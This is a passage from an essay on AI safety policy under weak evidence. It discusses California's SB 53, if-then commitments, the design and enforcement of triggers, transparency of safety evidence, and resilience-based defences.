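Bommasani and colleagues argue in their report that evidence-based policy should use predictions as well as observed harms. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. The comparison is too generous to AI forecasting, because physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from a precise theory. But the report's recommendations do not require that much certainty. It describes the evidence on the most severe risks as inconclusive and recommends ways to get more, including disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports. On a 2024 transparency index, developers scored an average of only 31% for how openly they described their measures to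 reduce risk.

The report took no position on any bill. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind Senate Bill 1047, expanded his new bill, SB 53, to follow many of the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. It omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

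SB 53 is a clear case of policy made on leading indicators. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody had shown that a frontier model had caused such an event. The test results had changed since the veto, but the new bill was also much less burdensome, and Anthropic endorsed it. In the break-even formula, the evidence for *p* had grown while *c* had fallen, so Newsom's signature does not show that the evidence of 2025 would have persuaded him to sign Senate Bill 1047.

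The law also uses training computation, rather than capability tests, to decide which models it covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general measures of company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. They thought computation worked best as an easily applied first filter.

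### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature that finds the evidence too weak for a restriction can decide in advance what evidence would be strong enough. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability before the developer's safeguards are ready, the developer must delay the model. People who think dangerous abilities are decades away can accept this because, if they are right, it will require little of them beyond testing.

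The first difficulty is measurement. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking when a trigger can be measured, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training computation does fairly well on all three, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability tests measure danger much more directly, but they require a finished model, and experts do not agree on which tests to trust. The number of users becomes clear only after release, which is too late for a rule about training.

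Companies that are allowed to decide whether a rule applies to them may exempt themselves. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether their tools are covered.

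Enforcement is also a weak point. A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to stop training. SB 53 partly fixes this by letting California fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's yearly revenue.

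The trigger must also leave enough time to act. Suppose that models become dangerous at a certain time horizon and that safeguards take a year to build. The trigger then has to be set at about 30% of that horizon if horizons double every seven months, and at about 10% if they double every 3.6 months. This is only an illustration, because time horizons do not measure danger directly. Faster progress therefore means either late warnings or more false alarms, unless developers prepare safeguards early, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

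### Publishing the evidence behind safety claims

After the incidents of summer 2026, there was much discussion of using outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and no company addresses all the important questions. Cotra thinks it is more urgent for companies and outside investigators to produce evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them.

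Investigators should then publish as much of that evidence as they can. Publication could let developers try one another's safety methods, which they rarely share in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator and present its verdict as proof of safety. If Cotra is right, the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of 2026 will have little to check until the companies make more precise claims.

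Full openness is not possible. METR described how it investigated the Hugging Face breach but did not release its prompts or code, and companies can insist on removing trade secrets. Cotra accepts that readers will still have to trust investigators not to lie. The case for publication is weaker in biology, where detailed test results could help an attacker. Government scientists with access to secret information may be better able to check those results than the public.

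### Preparing for harm of unknown probability

Another response to weak evidence is to prepare for harm without first estimating its probability. In December 2026 Régis and colleagues described a new guide for policymakers, written by three researchers with support from the Quebec AI institute Mila. The guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt. For instance, officials who know that AI can help with some hacking tasks can repair weak systems even if they don't know how many more attacks will follow.

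Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so the main defences should be email filters and secure browsers. They would defend against biological weapons mainly by screening people who try to buy dangerous materials. The idea has official support in Britain, whose AI minister called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

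Policies that build resilience require less evidence about AI because many defences also work against other dangers. Suppose a programme to detect and contain epidemics costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a fifth of the losses from a $1 trillion epidemic. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an epidemic is at least 0.5%, whatever the cause. If natural outbreaks already account for 0.4 percentage points (an invented figure), AI has to add only 0.1 points for the programme to break even.

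Officials still need some idea of which attacks are likely, because they cannot fix every weakness at once. Some defences take years to build, and others may not work against a new pathogen. The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI that finds software flaws to favour defenders. In 2026 the number of flaws that attackers exploited grew, but more slowly than the number published, which suggests that defenders kept part of the advantage.

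### Disagreements that evidence can and cannot settle

The two camps agree on much of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, Casper and colleagues, and the California report all support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency from developers. Narayanan and Kapoor call improved transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. A government in 2025 could therefore have adopted these measures without deciding which camp was right about catastrophic risk.

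Some of the remaining disputes are about facts, and research can show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how much reporting duties cost small companies, and how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. Progress may be slow. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament published three months after the Hugging Face breach, still described disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

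Other disputes, such as who should bear the burden of proof, are about values. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas for most software, a government must justify any restrictions. Better tests cannot determine which approach should apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But people can also reasonably object to risks that others impose on them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a driver can reduce the danger of driving by wearing a seat belt, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

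People also disagree about which outcomes are worst. Licensing might help governments monitor the most powerful models, but it could leave a few companies in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about that concentration of power, while someone who gives great weight to the lives of future generations may accept it to reduce even a small chance of extinction. Two officials who agree that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% could still vote differently on a licensing law.
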